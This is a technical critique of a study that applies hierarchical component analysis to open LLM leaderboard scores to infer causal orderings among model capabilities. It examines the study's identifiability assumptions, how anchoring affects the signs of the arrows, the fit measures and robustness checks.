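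Neither team tested this explanation, and the models' release dates only partly support it. Llama-2-70B, from 2023, is close to the main five, while Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-1.5B, both from 2024, are close to Mistral-7B. The mix of base models also differs between upload years, since nobody could fine-tune Llama-3-8B before 2024, so the break may be another effect of pooling base models.

Differences in test preparation may also affect what the factors measure. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning them on that benchmark's training questions. Fine-tuning raised the first component's share of the variance from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone. They suggest that the other components may partly reflect how much each model had already practised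 the task.

That doesn't rule out Jin and colleagues' second and third factors. The 24 benchmarks include neither IFEval nor MATH Lvl 5, and the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which favours a large first component that tracks pretraining computation. Within a domain, pretraining computation is constant and the models differ only in their fine-tuning, which the experiment equalised. But this also means controlling for the base model cannot distinguish a model that is better at mathematics from one that had more practice with mathematics tests.

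### Differences between domains as a source of information

In a pooled analysis, differences between base models are a nuisance. The method of Jin and colleagues depends on them. Suppose capability A influences capability B with weight 0.5 in one domain and 1.5 in another, and that test 1 measures A and test 2 measures B, though the analyst doesn't know this. Up to order and scale, ICA finds these independent sources:

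Domain 1: x₁ and x₂ − 0.5x₁
Domain 2: x₁ and x₂ − 1.5x₁

Domain 1, like any single domain, is consistent with there being no arrows and x₂ − 0.5x₁ being a capability itself. In domain 2, however, x₂ − 0.5x₁ is no longer independent of x₁. The same two capabilities can explain both domains if x₁ comes first and influences the other by a different amount in each. The reverse order fails because it would require the second source to be the one that stays the same. If the weight had been 0.5 in both domains, domain 2 would have added no information.

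The inference depends on G staying fixed. Suppose instead that A and B don't influence each other, but test 2 measures B + 0.5A in domain 1 and B + 1.5A in domain 2. ICA then returns exactly the same sources, although the domains differ only in how the test measures the capabilities. This could easily happen with MATH Lvl 5. If bad formatting lowers the scores of one base model's descendants more than those of another's, the two groups' scores depend on instruction following to different degrees. An analyst who assumes a fixed G will mistake this for a difference in how strongly instruction following influences mathematical reasoning.

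Comparing subspaces can't detect such a change. If the domains have different mixing matrices that span the same subspace, one can still write all the scores with a common G by recombining the factors separately in each domain. The close agreement among the five domains is therefore consistent with a shared mixing matrix, but it doesn't show that a factor means the same thing in all of them. The subspaces may also agree simply because the same four benchmarks dominate the PCA in each domain. Jin and colleagues find that their three factors reproduce four of the benchmarks almost perfectly and GPQA and MUSR less well, partly because scores on those two are low and PCA gives them little weight. In any domain where IFEval and MATH Lvl 5 each vary separately and BBH varies along with MMLU-Pro, those three patterns will largely determine the subspace.

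Jin and colleagues call similar subspaces necessary but not sufficient for their causal analysis. Qwen2-7B's subspace is within 0.03 of the other four in the main group, but the causal model fitted better without it, so they kept only the Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B domains, each with more than 150 models. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B also have similar subspaces, but with 65 and 94 models they were not among the eight largest domains and were left out of the main analysis. Because the researchers chose the final four partly by how well the model fitted, the good fit is weaker evidence for a shared causal order than if they had fixed the domains in advance.

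## The assumptions and what they allow to be identified

Jin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, hierarchical component analysis (HCA) can fit every domain perfectly only if it uses the true causal order. But even a perfect fit leaves the factors partly undetermined. This ambiguity affects the sign of the arrow from instruction following to mathematical reasoning, and which of the two comes last.

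### The theorem and its proof

In domain k, the linear causal model is z = W_k z + D_k ε. The subscript marks the arrow weights and source sizes as specific to the domain, while G and H are shared. Apart from the order and signs of the rows, ICA on domain k gives the matrix

M_k = D_k⁻¹(I − W_k)H.

Each row of M_k turns a model's scores into one source variable. If the factors are numbered in causal order, W_k has nonzero entries only below its diagonal. The row of M_k for z₁ is then a multiple of the first row of H, the row for z₂ combines the first two rows of H, and the row for z₃ combines all three.

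Theorem 1 has these conditions:

- There are at least as many domains as factors.
- ICA is exact, meaning that it returns M_k without error.
- Within each domain, the source variables are independent, non-Gaussian and differently distributed.
- The arrow weights vary enough between domains. For a factor with one direct cause, the weight must differ between at least two domains. For a factor with two, plot the pair of incoming weights as one point per domain; the points must not all lie on a straight line.
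- The causal graph is complete, so every factor directly influences every later one.

HCA then finds the causal order, and each factor that it recovers is the true factor, possibly rescaled, plus multiples of the factors before it. (The printed theorem omits the factor itself from this mixture, but the proof includes it.)

Because of the last condition, HCA puts an arrow between every pair of factors and estimates only the order and the weights, so the presence of an arrow in its output is assumed rather than discovered. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this is restrictive, since z₁ and z₂ might both influence z₃ without either influencing the other.

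The first step of the proof is to show that the true order fits. The rows for z₁ point in the same direction in every domain, which gives the first row of H up to scale. Once the component along that direction is removed from the rows for z₂, the remainders are parallel too. The same is true of the rows for z₃ once their components along the first two directions are removed.

It then has to rule out every other order. If z₂ is placed first, its row is a combination of two rows of H, in proportions that change with the weight of the arrow from z₁, so the rows point in different directions in different domains. In general, the remainders for a factor are parallel only if all its causes have already been placed. Placing different factors first in different domains also fails, because their rows could be parallel only if each factor were a cause of the other, which is impossible in a graph without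 cycles.

The theorem adapts one from *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023). The algorithm in that paper matched sources across domains by their distributions, so each source had to keep the same distribution in every domain. HCA instead tries every possible matching, which is feasible with three factors. HCA's proof doesn't seem to need the sources to have different distributions, so this condition may be left over from the earlier theorem.

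These results assume a perfect fit. If the fit is only approximate, the theorem does not bound the error in the order or the factors.

### Why other theorems ask for cleaner data

Most identifiability results in this field assume interventions on one latent variable at a time. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) use the same linear equations as HCA. They prove that one intervention on each latent variable is enough to identify the model, and that if any variable lacks one, different models can fit the data equally well.

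The type of intervention also matters. A perfect (or hard) intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, while a soft one only changes how it depends on them. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) shows that one perfect intervention per latent variable is sufficient to recover the parameters and, in the worst case, necessary. With soft interventions, a set of different graphs and parameters fits the data equally well. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) doesn't require the mixing or the causal model to be linear, but it needs two different perfect interventions on each variable. Every solution that fits the data then agrees on the strengths of the causal influences, which HCA cannot guarantee.

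A perfect intervention on a language model's mathematical reasoning would have to make that ability independent of instruction following, and nobody knows how to do that by fine-tuning. Jin and Syrgkanis raise the more basic difficulty that one can hardly target a single latent variable before knowing what the latent variables are. Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang (2023), in *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances*, likewise call it an over-simplification to assume that each domain comes from a perfect intervention on one variable. They assume only that certain properties of some latent variables, such as their variance, stay the same across domains. Their method can then separate these stable variables from the rest, which is a more modest goal than recovering a graph.

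When domains differ in unspecified ways, as base models do, less can be identified unless the model is restricted in some other way. In *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) allow nonlinear mixing and nonlinear causal relations, and assume that the graph is sparse and that the causal influences change sufficiently across domains. They recover the "moralized" graph, which has no arrowheads and links each variable to its causes, its effects and the other causes of its effects. If three capabilities are ordered so that each directly influences all later ones, the moralized graph is a triangle whatever the order, so it would not answer Jin and colleagues' question.

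HCA infers causal direction from such domains by assuming linearity and non-Gaussian sources. Under those assumptions, Jin and Syrgkanis need only d domains for d latent variables, as long as all the weights vary. If each domain instead comes from a soft intervention on a single variable, the number of domains needed in the worst case grows with d². Having d interventions on each variable is enough, so nine are enough for three capabilities. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026), which focuses on identifiability theory, extends the study of general domains to mixing functions of no fixed form. This matters for benchmarks because accuracies are unlikely to be linear in the latent capabilities.

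### What the ambiguity does to the arrows

Jin and Syrgkanis also prove that no algorithm can do better in this setting. For any model that meets their conditions, another model fits equally well but has factors that have absorbed some of the earlier ones. A factor can absorb one of its direct causes if that cause also directly influences everything the factor influences. In a complete graph, every earlier factor meets this condition. In a pure chain from z₁ to z₂ to z₃, z₁ does not directly influence z₃, so z₂ cannot absorb z₁, and the data would determine z₂ up to scale.

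Jin and colleagues call the ambiguity benign. They do not work out its effect on the arrow weights, but it takes only a few lines. Write the equation for z₃ in one domain as

z₃ = a z₁ + b z₂ + d ε₃.

Now pick any number c and define a new factor z₃* = z₃ + c z₂. Then

z₃* = a z₁ + (b + c) z₂ + d ε₃.

The source variable and the causal order are the same as before, and a compensating change in G keeps every score the same. But the weight b of the arrow from z₂ to z₃ has risen by the same c in every domain. Some choices of c make b positive in every domain and others make it negative in every domain, so the data cannot show whether z₂ helps or harms z₃. If the analyst has fixed the scale and sign of both factors, the data can show that b is larger in one domain than in another, because c cancels from the difference.

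The arrow from z₁ to z₃ is less well determined still. Replacing z₂ by z₂* = z₂ + c z₁ turns the equation into

z₃ = (a − cb) z₁ + b z₂* + d ε₃.

The change in the weight from z₁ now depends on b, which differs between domains, so even the differences between base models depend on the choice of c.

To settle on one version, Jin and colleagues anchor each factor to a benchmark. They regress the factor on the earlier factors and one benchmark score, pick the benchmark that gives the highest R² (the share of variance explained), and subtract the contribution of the earlier factors. They publish the matrices from before this step as well as the final graphs, so one can compute the z₂-to-z₃ weight in both versions:

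| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anchoring | −0.69 | −0.63 | −0.15 | −0.23 |
| After anchoring, as in the published graphs | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Multiplying the first row by 0.575 (a change of units) and adding 0.67 gives the second row to two decimal places, as the algebra predicts. Both rows describe the same fit to the same data. The positive sign of the published arrow comes from the anchoring. The data support only the claim that the weight is higher in the two Qwen domains than in the two Llama domains.

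The names of the factors also depend on the choice of anchor. Jin and colleagues anchored z₃ to MATH Lvl 5, with an R² of 1.00, but their table also reports 1.00 for IFEval, compared with 0.43 for BBH and less than 0.2 for the other three benchmarks. IFEval and MATH Lvl 5 tie because the anchored z₂ is a mixture of the two, with coefficients of 0.93 and 0.77. Once z₁ and z₂ are known, either score practically determines the other. One could therefore add multiples of z₁ and z₂ to z₃, as the theorem allows, to get a last factor that matches IFEval. The chain would then end with instruction following, and the arrow into it would be stronger for the Llama models (about 0.8) than for the Qwen models (about 0.6).

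If every condition holds, the fit determines z₁ up to scale and which scores are combinations of z₁ and z₂, but it gives no reason to place instruction following before mathematics. A preference for MATH Lvl 5 as the last anchor needs another basis, such as the intuition that one must understand a format before giving a mathematical answer in it.

Psychologists face the same naming problem with questionnaires. In *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) discuss a causal analysis of nearly 20,000 people's answers to 50 personality questions. They write that a hidden variable in such a graph may match a known trait, but it may also mix several groups of questions, capture a style of responding, or arise from the method's assumptions. A language model's tendency to follow answer formats resembles a style of responding, and it could affect scores on both IFEval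 and MATH Lvl 5.

### How much the data could have refuted

Data can violate the assumption of a shared order, and counting the constraints it imposes shows how strong it is. (This count is not in the paper.) Suppose there are three factors and the domains already share a three-dimensional subspace of scores. In each domain, the first row of M_k gives a direction, and the first two rows together give a plane containing it. Specifying the direction takes two numbers, and specifying a plane through it takes one more. The first domain can have any values for these three numbers, but each further domain has to match them, so K domains give 3(K − 1) constraints. A single domain gives none, and four domains give nine.

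HCA has considerable freedom in how it satisfies these nine constraints. The rows of each M_k can be ordered in 3! = 6 ways, so four domains give 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. HCA tries them all and keeps the best. As a rough guide, suppose each constraint had a 45% chance of holding by luck, independently of the others. A search through unrelated domains would then find about one combination that passed all nine, since 1,296 × 0.45⁹ ≈ 1. At 20%, the expected number is below 0.001. How serious a test the search is therefore depends on how strictly "a good fit" is defined.

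Jin and colleagues measure fit by the maximum inexactness coefficient (MIC). They express each recovered source variable as a weighted sum of the independent sources that ICA found, with squared weights that add up to 1. A domain's inexactness is the sum of the squared weights on the wrong sources, divided by the number of factors. The MIC is the largest inexactness of any domain and can range from 0 to 1. For their four domains, it was 0.04.

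It is hard to tell whether that is small, because the researchers give no null distribution (the range of values HCA would return for domains with no common order), and nobody appears to have published one since. One could be built by simulation, repeatedly drawing unrelated matrices for the four domains and running the same search. The simulation would also have to include the choice of domains, since the researchers picked the final four partly by their MIC.

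The MIC would also be low if the arrow weights were the same in every domain, because the matrices M_k would then agree up to the scale of their rows and all six causal orders would fit perfectly. A convincing result therefore needs a clear gap between the best order and the next best, but Jin and colleagues report only the lowest MIC for each set of domains. They note that the MIC does not capture one kind of error, and they also compare the matrices that HCA fits directly with those from ICA, finding a relative error between 16% and 23%.

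### The assumptions against the leaderboard

The published weights of the arrows into z₃ from z₁ and z₂ are (0.06, 0.27), (0.00, 0.31), (−0.20, 0.59) and (−0.22, 0.54), in the order of the table above. The theorem requires that these four points not lie on a line, but they nearly do. A straight line predicts the first weight from the second to within about 0.03, mainly because the two Llama models resemble each other and so do the two Qwen models.

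This near-failure means that a suitable redefinition of z₂ and z₃ would almost remove the direct arrow from z₁ to z₃, leaving nearly a pure chain. That does not by itself undermine the causal order. But the case for putting z₂ before z₃ depends on variation in the weight between them, and nearly all of that variation comes from one difference between two model families.

The assumption that accuracy is linearly related to capability must fail somewhere, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% or fall far below the chance score. When Kearns transformed the scores to account for these limits, his dominant factor split in two. Jin and colleagues themselves use S-shaped curves to relate scores to pretraining compute.

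Curvature could produce the contrast between Llama and Qwen. Suppose that in every base model, instruction following and mathematics rise together one for one in log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is accuracy. A small gain in log-odds raises accuracy by p(1 − p) times that gain. Llama-3-8B starts from 12% on IFEval and 5% on MATH Lvl 5, so each extra point on IFEval goes with 0.0475/0.1056 = 0.45 points on MATH. Qwen2.5-14B starts from 36% and 29%, and the same calculation gives 0.89. Fitting straight lines would therefore give Qwen a weight 0.44 higher, although we assumed the same relation between the two skills in both models. The published difference between these two models is 0.27.

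**Independent sources.** The recovered sources are not fully independent. In the matrices that Jin and colleagues publish, rescaled to correlations, the sources of z₂ and z₃ correlate at 0.39 for Llama-3-8B, 0.32 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 for Qwen2.5-14B. The MIC can still be low because it averages squares. If two sources each leak into the other with a weight of 0.2, they correlate at about 0.39, but the leakage adds only (0.04 + 0.04)/3 ≈ 0.03 to the MIC.

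In three of the four domains, the leftover correlation is between the factors whose order is most in doubt. A common cause, such as a fine-tuning recipe that covers both instructions and mathematics, would produce this correlation. When Jin and colleagues removed the models that scored worse on average than their own base model, the MIC rose to 0.13. They attribute the rise to the greater influence of GPQA and MUSR, the two benchmarks that their factors reproduce least well.

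Fine-tuning recipes, which remain confounders within a domain, may also differ between base models. Jin and colleagues give an example in a warning about a separate analysis of theirs: researchers may choose Qwen more often for mathematical work because Qwen responds better to such work. If more Qwen developers train on instructions and mathematics together, the two skills will be more strongly correlated in the Qwen domains. In HCA, this would appear as a stronger causal arrow between the skills, even if the base model's capabilities were no different.

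The analysis assumes that each model is an independent observation, but many developers fine-tune someone else's fine-tuned model, upload several versions of their own, or merge models by combining their parameters without further training. A merged model is not independent of the models it combines. If its capabilities lie between theirs, merging also makes the distribution of capabilities closer to a Gaussian, because averages of independent quantities tend towards one. This is a problem for ICA, which relies on the capabilities being non-Gaussian.

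If near-duplicates are as common as Ilić and Gignac found on the earlier leaderboard, removing them would leave only about 50 of the 332 models in the Qwen2.5-14B domain.

The method assumes **no feedback** between capabilities, because a causal graph without cycles cannot represent two capabilities that improve each other. Yet Jin and colleagues cite research in which training on code helped reasoning and reasoning helped coding. If the strengths of both influences varied between domains, feedback would worsen the fit, so the MIC can help detect it. But feedback could go undetected if one of the strengths were constant. If A influences B with strength u and B influences A with strength v, the two sources are proportional to B − uA and A − vB. When only v varies, B − uA is the same combination in every domain, so an algorithm that assumes no cycles would identify it as the first capability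 and fit the data perfectly.

**The method assumes enough data.** ICA is exact only with unlimited data, so limited samples cause errors even when every other assumption holds. Jin and Syrgkanis tested their algorithm on samples from 160 random causal models with five, eight or ten latent variables, and it recovered the correct graph in about 80% of cases. Three factors should be easier to recover, but the leaderboard's domains are small and the model that generated its scores is not known to be linear.

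Jin and colleagues note that very few studies give finite-sample guarantees for causal representation learning. They found that adding two smaller domains changed the meaning of z₁. They report no confidence intervals for the weights, but resampling the models within each domain and rerunning HCA would provide them and show how often HCA recovers the same order.

### A test with known causes

Nobody knows the true capabilities of the models on the leaderboard, so HCA's factors can't be checked against them. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested other methods on a physical device whose hidden variables are known. The device is a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarizers in between. The hidden variables are the five settings the researchers control: the brightness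 of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the polarizers. The methods receive only camera images and sensor readings. An ordinary network trained with the correct answers could recover all five settings from the images, so the images contain enough information to identify them.

Contrastive causal representation learning was the method closest to HCA in its use of several domains. It assumes a linear causal model and one intervention on each variable. Gamella and colleagues chose the settings to satisfy those assumptions exactly and collected 10,000 images in each of six domains. They then repeated the test on images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

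| | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between recovered and true variables (1 is perfect) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Errors in the causal graph (0 is perfect) | 7.6 | 2.0 |

On the real images, the method also returned very different graphs when run from five random starting points. Gamella and colleagues conclude that it is highly sensitive to measurement noise, which its implementation assumes is absent.

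The other two methods had trouble even without noise. One compares different sets of measurements to find the variables they share. It recovered the light's colour but not the polarizer angles, although one of its inputs was an almost direct reading of the angle. The other, CITRIS, is a method for sequences over time. It should have matched each recovered variable to one true setting with an R² near 1, but the R² averaged 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data. Gamella and colleagues could not establish why, but suspect a combination of wrong assumptions and difficulties in training the networks.

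HCA was not tested, and part of the result may not apply to it. It unmixes six scores instead of an image, and uses linear algebra where the other methods train neural networks. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a method can find a real causal order, because the researchers imposed the causal relations among the settings. But HCA shares the assumption that seems to have made the contrastive method fail. Its equation x = Gz has no error term, although benchmark scores are noisy too.

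## The capability graphs found on public leaderboards

The main run of HCA covered the Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B domains, in a dataset that Jin and colleagues put at over 1,500 models. For Llama-3-8B, the published graph amounts to three equations:

z₁ = 5.69 ε₁
z₂ = 2.76 z₁ + 24 ε₂
z₃ = 0.06 z₁ + 0.27 z₂ + 4.08 ε₃

(The figure has a minus sign before 5.69, but ICA cannot determine the sign of a source.) Every source has a standard deviation of 1, so the number in front of it is the typical size of the variation it adds. The other domains have equations of the same form:

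| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow z₁ → z₂ | 2.76 | 1.52 | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| Arrow z₁ → z₃ | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| Arrow z₂ → z₃ | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Size of z₁'s source | 5.7 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Size of z₂'s source | 24 | 23 | 18 | 16 |
| Size of z₃'s source | 4.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

Jin and colleagues call z₁ general capability, z₂ instruction following and z₃ advanced mathematical reasoning. The choice of how to anchor the factors changes the absolute weights of the arrows but not the share of a benchmark's variance that comes from each source. Because z₃ is almost identical to the MATH Lvl 5 score, one can calculate these shares for MATH from the table, treating the sources as independent. In all four domains, z₂'s source accounts for 53% to 57% of the variance, the source specific to z₃ for 21% to 38%, and z₁'s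 source for the rest. If the names are right, most of the difference in mathematics scores between models with the same base model comes from something other than mathematical reasoning.

The MIC of 0.04 comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which fits worst of the four by this measure (0.038), while Qwen2.5-7B fits best (0.016). Among all subsets of the five domains with similar subspaces, the four subsets with the lowest MIC all leave out Qwen2-7B. Jin and colleagues suggest that models fine-tuned from Qwen2-7B may not follow the same causal pattern.

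The fit looks worse on two other measures. After removing the earlier factors, HCA builds each factor from directions that should be parallel across domains. The "rank-one error" is the variation that a single shared direction fails to capture. It is 0.05 for z₁, 0.13 for z₂ and 0.02 for z₃, so the directions differ most across domains for z₂, the middle factor in the chain. The relative error in reproducing each domain's ICA matrix ranges from 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.23 for Qwen2.5-14B. The three factors also leave a much larger squared error on MUSR than on the other five benchmarks, so the graph provides little information about what MUSR measures.

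### How the factors got their names

HCA returns weights without labels. After anchoring, these are the weights that turn a model's scores into its three factors:

| Benchmark | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −0.04 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| BBH | 0.42 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| MATH Lvl 5 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| GPQA | 0.16 | −0.19 | 0.04 |
| MUSR | 0.21 | −0.26 | −0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | −0.27 | −0.01 |

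The names come from the regressions that Jin and colleagues used for anchoring. For z₁, BBH and MMLU-Pro tied with an R² of 0.96, followed by GPQA at 0.73. For z₂, IFEval reached 0.92, followed by MATH Lvl 5 at 0.66. The other four benchmarks were between 0.53 and 0.58, but those regressions also included z₁, which may explain much of the fit. The regressions appear to pool the four domains, so differences between base models can raise the R² values. Grouping by base model was supposed to remove this problem.

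The second column doesn't look much like instruction following. A model that gains 10 points on MATH Lvl 5 and nothing elsewhere gains 7.7 points of z₂. The theorem also allows any multiple of z₁ to be added to z₂. Adding 0.6 z₁ brings the weights on BBH and MMLU-Pro to nearly zero and those on GPQA and MUSR to about −0.1, while IFEval has a weight of 0.91 and MATH 0.84. In this equally valid version, z₂ is close to the sum of the IFEval and MATH scores.

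IFEval and MATH Lvl 5 are also the leaderboard's only free-text tests, so z₂ could just as well represent how reliably a model produces a complete answer in the required form, or the difference between free-text and multiple-choice tests. An analyst could check by adding a free-text test of an unrelated skill, such as translation. If z₂ also had a large weight on that test, the name "instruction following" would be wrong or at least too narrow.

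Inverting the weights shows how the factors are supposed to produce the scores. (Jin and colleagues define the mixing matrix as this inverse; the numbers here are calculated from their rounded weights.) For the two free-text benchmarks it gives approximately

IFEval = 0.8 z₁ + 1.1 z₂ − 0.9 z₃
MATH Lvl 5 = z₃.

The minus sign is surprising. In the model, raising only z₃ by enough to add 10 points on MATH lowers IFEval by about 9 points. Anchoring cannot remove this effect, because adding earlier factors to later ones leaves the last column of the mixing matrix unchanged up to scale. There is no obvious reason why a pure improvement in mathematical reasoning would lower IFEval scores, but narrow fine-tuning on mathematics might, and Jin and colleagues note that such fine-tuning often makes a model worse at other tasks. The last source, z₃, may therefore describe how far a developer specialised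 a model in mathematics at the expense of everything else.

The source of z₂ raises both IFEval and MATH scores. If an intervention acts on that source alone and raises IFEval by 10 points, then by the same calculation MATH should rise by about 3 points for Llama-3-8B, 4 for Llama-3.1-8B, 11 for Qwen2.5-7B and 9 for Qwen2.5-14B. The other four benchmarks should move by less than 2 points. These figures don't depend on the anchoring either, so they are a better target for an experiment than the arrow weights.

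### Whether the first factor is general capability

The name of z₁ has more support. The weights of z₁ are positive on every benchmark except IFEval, where the weight is close to zero, and are largest on the two benchmarks with the widest range of subjects. In the inverted matrix, z₁ directly raises IFEval, BBH, GPQA, MUSR and MMLU-Pro, and affects MATH through z₂.

Jin and colleagues add an argument from scaling. They took the officially released models on the leaderboard, both pretrained and fine-tuned, and fitted each benchmark score Y with

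Y ≈ L / (1 + exp(−k(log C − log C₀))) + αT + b,

where C is pretraining compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. T is 1 for fine-tuned models and 0 for pretrained ones, so α is the average change that goes with fine-tuning at equal compute. The remaining letters are constants that set the position, steepness and height of the S-shaped curve.

| Benchmark | R² | α, in points |
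|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | −4.1 |
| BBH | 0.57 | −1.7 |
| GPQA | 0.48 | −2.2 |
| MATH Lvl 5 | 0.41 | +0.7 |
| IFEval | 0.36 | +12.8 |
| MUSR | 0.18 | +1.7 |

The two benchmarks with the most weight in z₁ follow compute most closely, and fine-tuning does not improve either of them on average. Jin and colleagues conclude that pretraining compute predominantly determines general capability and that later training adds comparatively little. "Predominantly" somewhat overstates an R² of 0.57, and the R² for MATH is nearly as high.

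A later study of prescriptive scaling by the same four researchers, Zhang and colleagues, supports the division between the benchmarks. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of fine-tuned models exceed at a given level of pretraining compute. They fitted this ceiling to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On BBH, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MUSR, the proportion of newer models under the ceiling was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Lvl 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, newer models exceeded the ceiling too often. Pretrained models were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH and IFEval. So developers kept getting better mathematics and instruction following from the same compute, but found little more to gain on the benchmarks that dominate z₁.

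All of this concerns differences between base models, which are not in HCA's input. Within a domain, compute is constant, so it cannot explain why some models have a higher z₁ than others. The scaling curve shows that BBH scores reflect general capability when comparing Llama-3-8B with Qwen2.5-14B, but it does not show whether they do when comparing two descendants of Llama-3-8B.

As a robustness check, Jin and colleagues removed the models that scored worse on average than their own base model, and the variance on BBH and MMLU-Pro fell considerably. Removing low scorers always reduces variance to some extent, but the size of the drop suggests that a good part of z₁'s variation comes from fine-tuning that went wrong. Within a domain, z₁ may largely measure how much of the base model's ability survived fine-tuning. An arrow from z₁ to z₂ would then mean that damaging a model also makes it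 worse at following instructions. This causal claim may well be true, but it gives no reason to expect that making an undamaged model more capable would improve its instruction following.

### Applying the factors to other base models

Jin and colleagues warn that their causal conclusions apply only to the four base models. To test how far the factors keep their meanings elsewhere, they calculated the factors for seven other domains with the same unmixing matrix. They then predicted those factors from the benchmarks, using the regressions fitted to the original four domains. An R² below zero means the predictions were less accurate than using the domain's average for every model.

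| Domain | R² for z₁, from BBH | R² for z₂, from IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| The original four | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.01 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.20 | −1.18 |

The R² for z₃ was at least 0.99 in every domain, but only because z₃ is just the MATH score. The two domains where BBH failed to predict z₁ have the smallest base models. If the models derived from them mostly guess on BBH, their BBH scores contain little information about any capability.

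The regression results don't match the subspace results. The subspace for Llama-2-7B is 0.22 to 0.26 away from those of the original four domains, so Jin and colleagues would not count it as sharing their mixing matrix, yet the regressions work better there than in the original domains. The subspace for Qwen2.5-3B is practically the same as the original ones, but the regressions work less well. A high R² in this test therefore shows that a benchmark is a good stand-in for a factor, but it isn't evidence that the causal graph applies.

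### Repeating the analysis with other data

Jin and colleagues repeated the main analysis in three ways. They added the Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B domains, they removed the badly fine-tuned models, and they switched to the leaderboard's first version, which used six different benchmarks.

| Run | z₁, z₂ and z₃ most resemble | Weights of the arrow z₂ → z₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Main, four domains | BBH and MMLU-Pro; IFEval; MATH Lvl 5 | Llama 0.27, 0.31; Qwen 0.59, 0.54 |
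| Two domains added | A trade-off between general and specialised skills; IFEval; MATH Lvl 5 | Llama 0.12, 0.14, 0.19; Qwen 0.55, 0.41, 0.57 |
| Badly fine-tuned models removed | BBH, with more weight on GPQA and MUSR; IFEval; MATH Lvl 5 | Llama −0.36, −0.33; Qwen 0.32, 0.06 |
| First leaderboard, five domains | TruthfulQA; ARC; GSM8K | 0.42 to 2.34 |

**The first place in the order** is not stable. With the two extra domains, z₁ no longer represents general reasoning. It sets BBH and MMLU-Pro against IFEval and MATH. The sizes of the sources suggest what happened. In the main run for Llama-3-8B, the first source has a size of 5.7 and the second 24. In the six-domain run, the first has a size of 24 and the second 5.9. The same reversal occurs in the other three original domains, as if the first two sources had changed places. (Sizes depend on the units of the factors, so this isn't proof.)

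Jin and colleagues offer a similar explanation. In the ICA results for these domains, they found one source that combines BBH with MMLU-Pro and another that contrasts them with IFEval and MATH. Putting either source first gives a similar error. They suspect that the domains don't differ enough, given the limited data, to determine the order. In a blog post about the paper, they accept that the link from z₁ to z₂ is more sensitive to the choice of base models than the link from z₂ to z₃. But the claim that developers should work on general capability first depends on the link from z₁ to z₂, which is half of the published chain.

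On the first leaderboard, the order runs from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, to ARC, a set of school science questions, and then to GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Jin and colleagues describe these as truthfulness, general reasoning and mathematical reasoning, so here too general reasoning does not come first. The fit is very good, as no domain's inexactness is above 0.03 across Llama-2-13B, Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B.

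But the arrow from truthfulness to general reasoning has nearly the same weight in all five domains, between 0.31 and 0.46. HCA can distinguish cause from effect only by how much a weight varies across domains. With so little variation, one could define a new factor, general reasoning minus about 0.4 times truthfulness, and place it before truthfulness with only a small loss of fit. I would not draw any conclusions from the order of truthfulness and general reasoning.

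Mathematics comes last in all four runs. The six-domain run shows why this can happen even when the first factor changes. The first two factors span roughly the same plane of scores in both runs, and the last factor is whatever lies outside that plane. The result from the first leaderboard is more informative because it comes from different benchmarks and mostly different base models. Together, the two leaderboards support placing general reasoning ahead of mathematics.

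They don't do the same for instruction following. The first leaderboard had no test of it, and on the second, IFEval could replace MATH as the anchor of the last factor. Test format is a possible explanation here as well, because on both leaderboards HCA put multiple-choice benchmarks first and a free-text one last. GSM8K was the only test on the first leaderboard with free-text answers.

Removing the badly fine-tuned models casts doubt on the sign of the last arrow, from z₂ to z₃. Jin and colleagues say that the overall pattern stays the same. But if the labels in their figure are in the same positions as in the main graphs, this arrow is negative for both Llama models, which would mean that better instruction following makes them worse at mathematics. The caption confirms the positions of only some of the labels. If the two labels on the arrows into z₃ were swapped, the arrow would still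 be negative for Qwen2.5-14B (−0.51), but positive for the Llama models (0.31 and 0.27) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.12).

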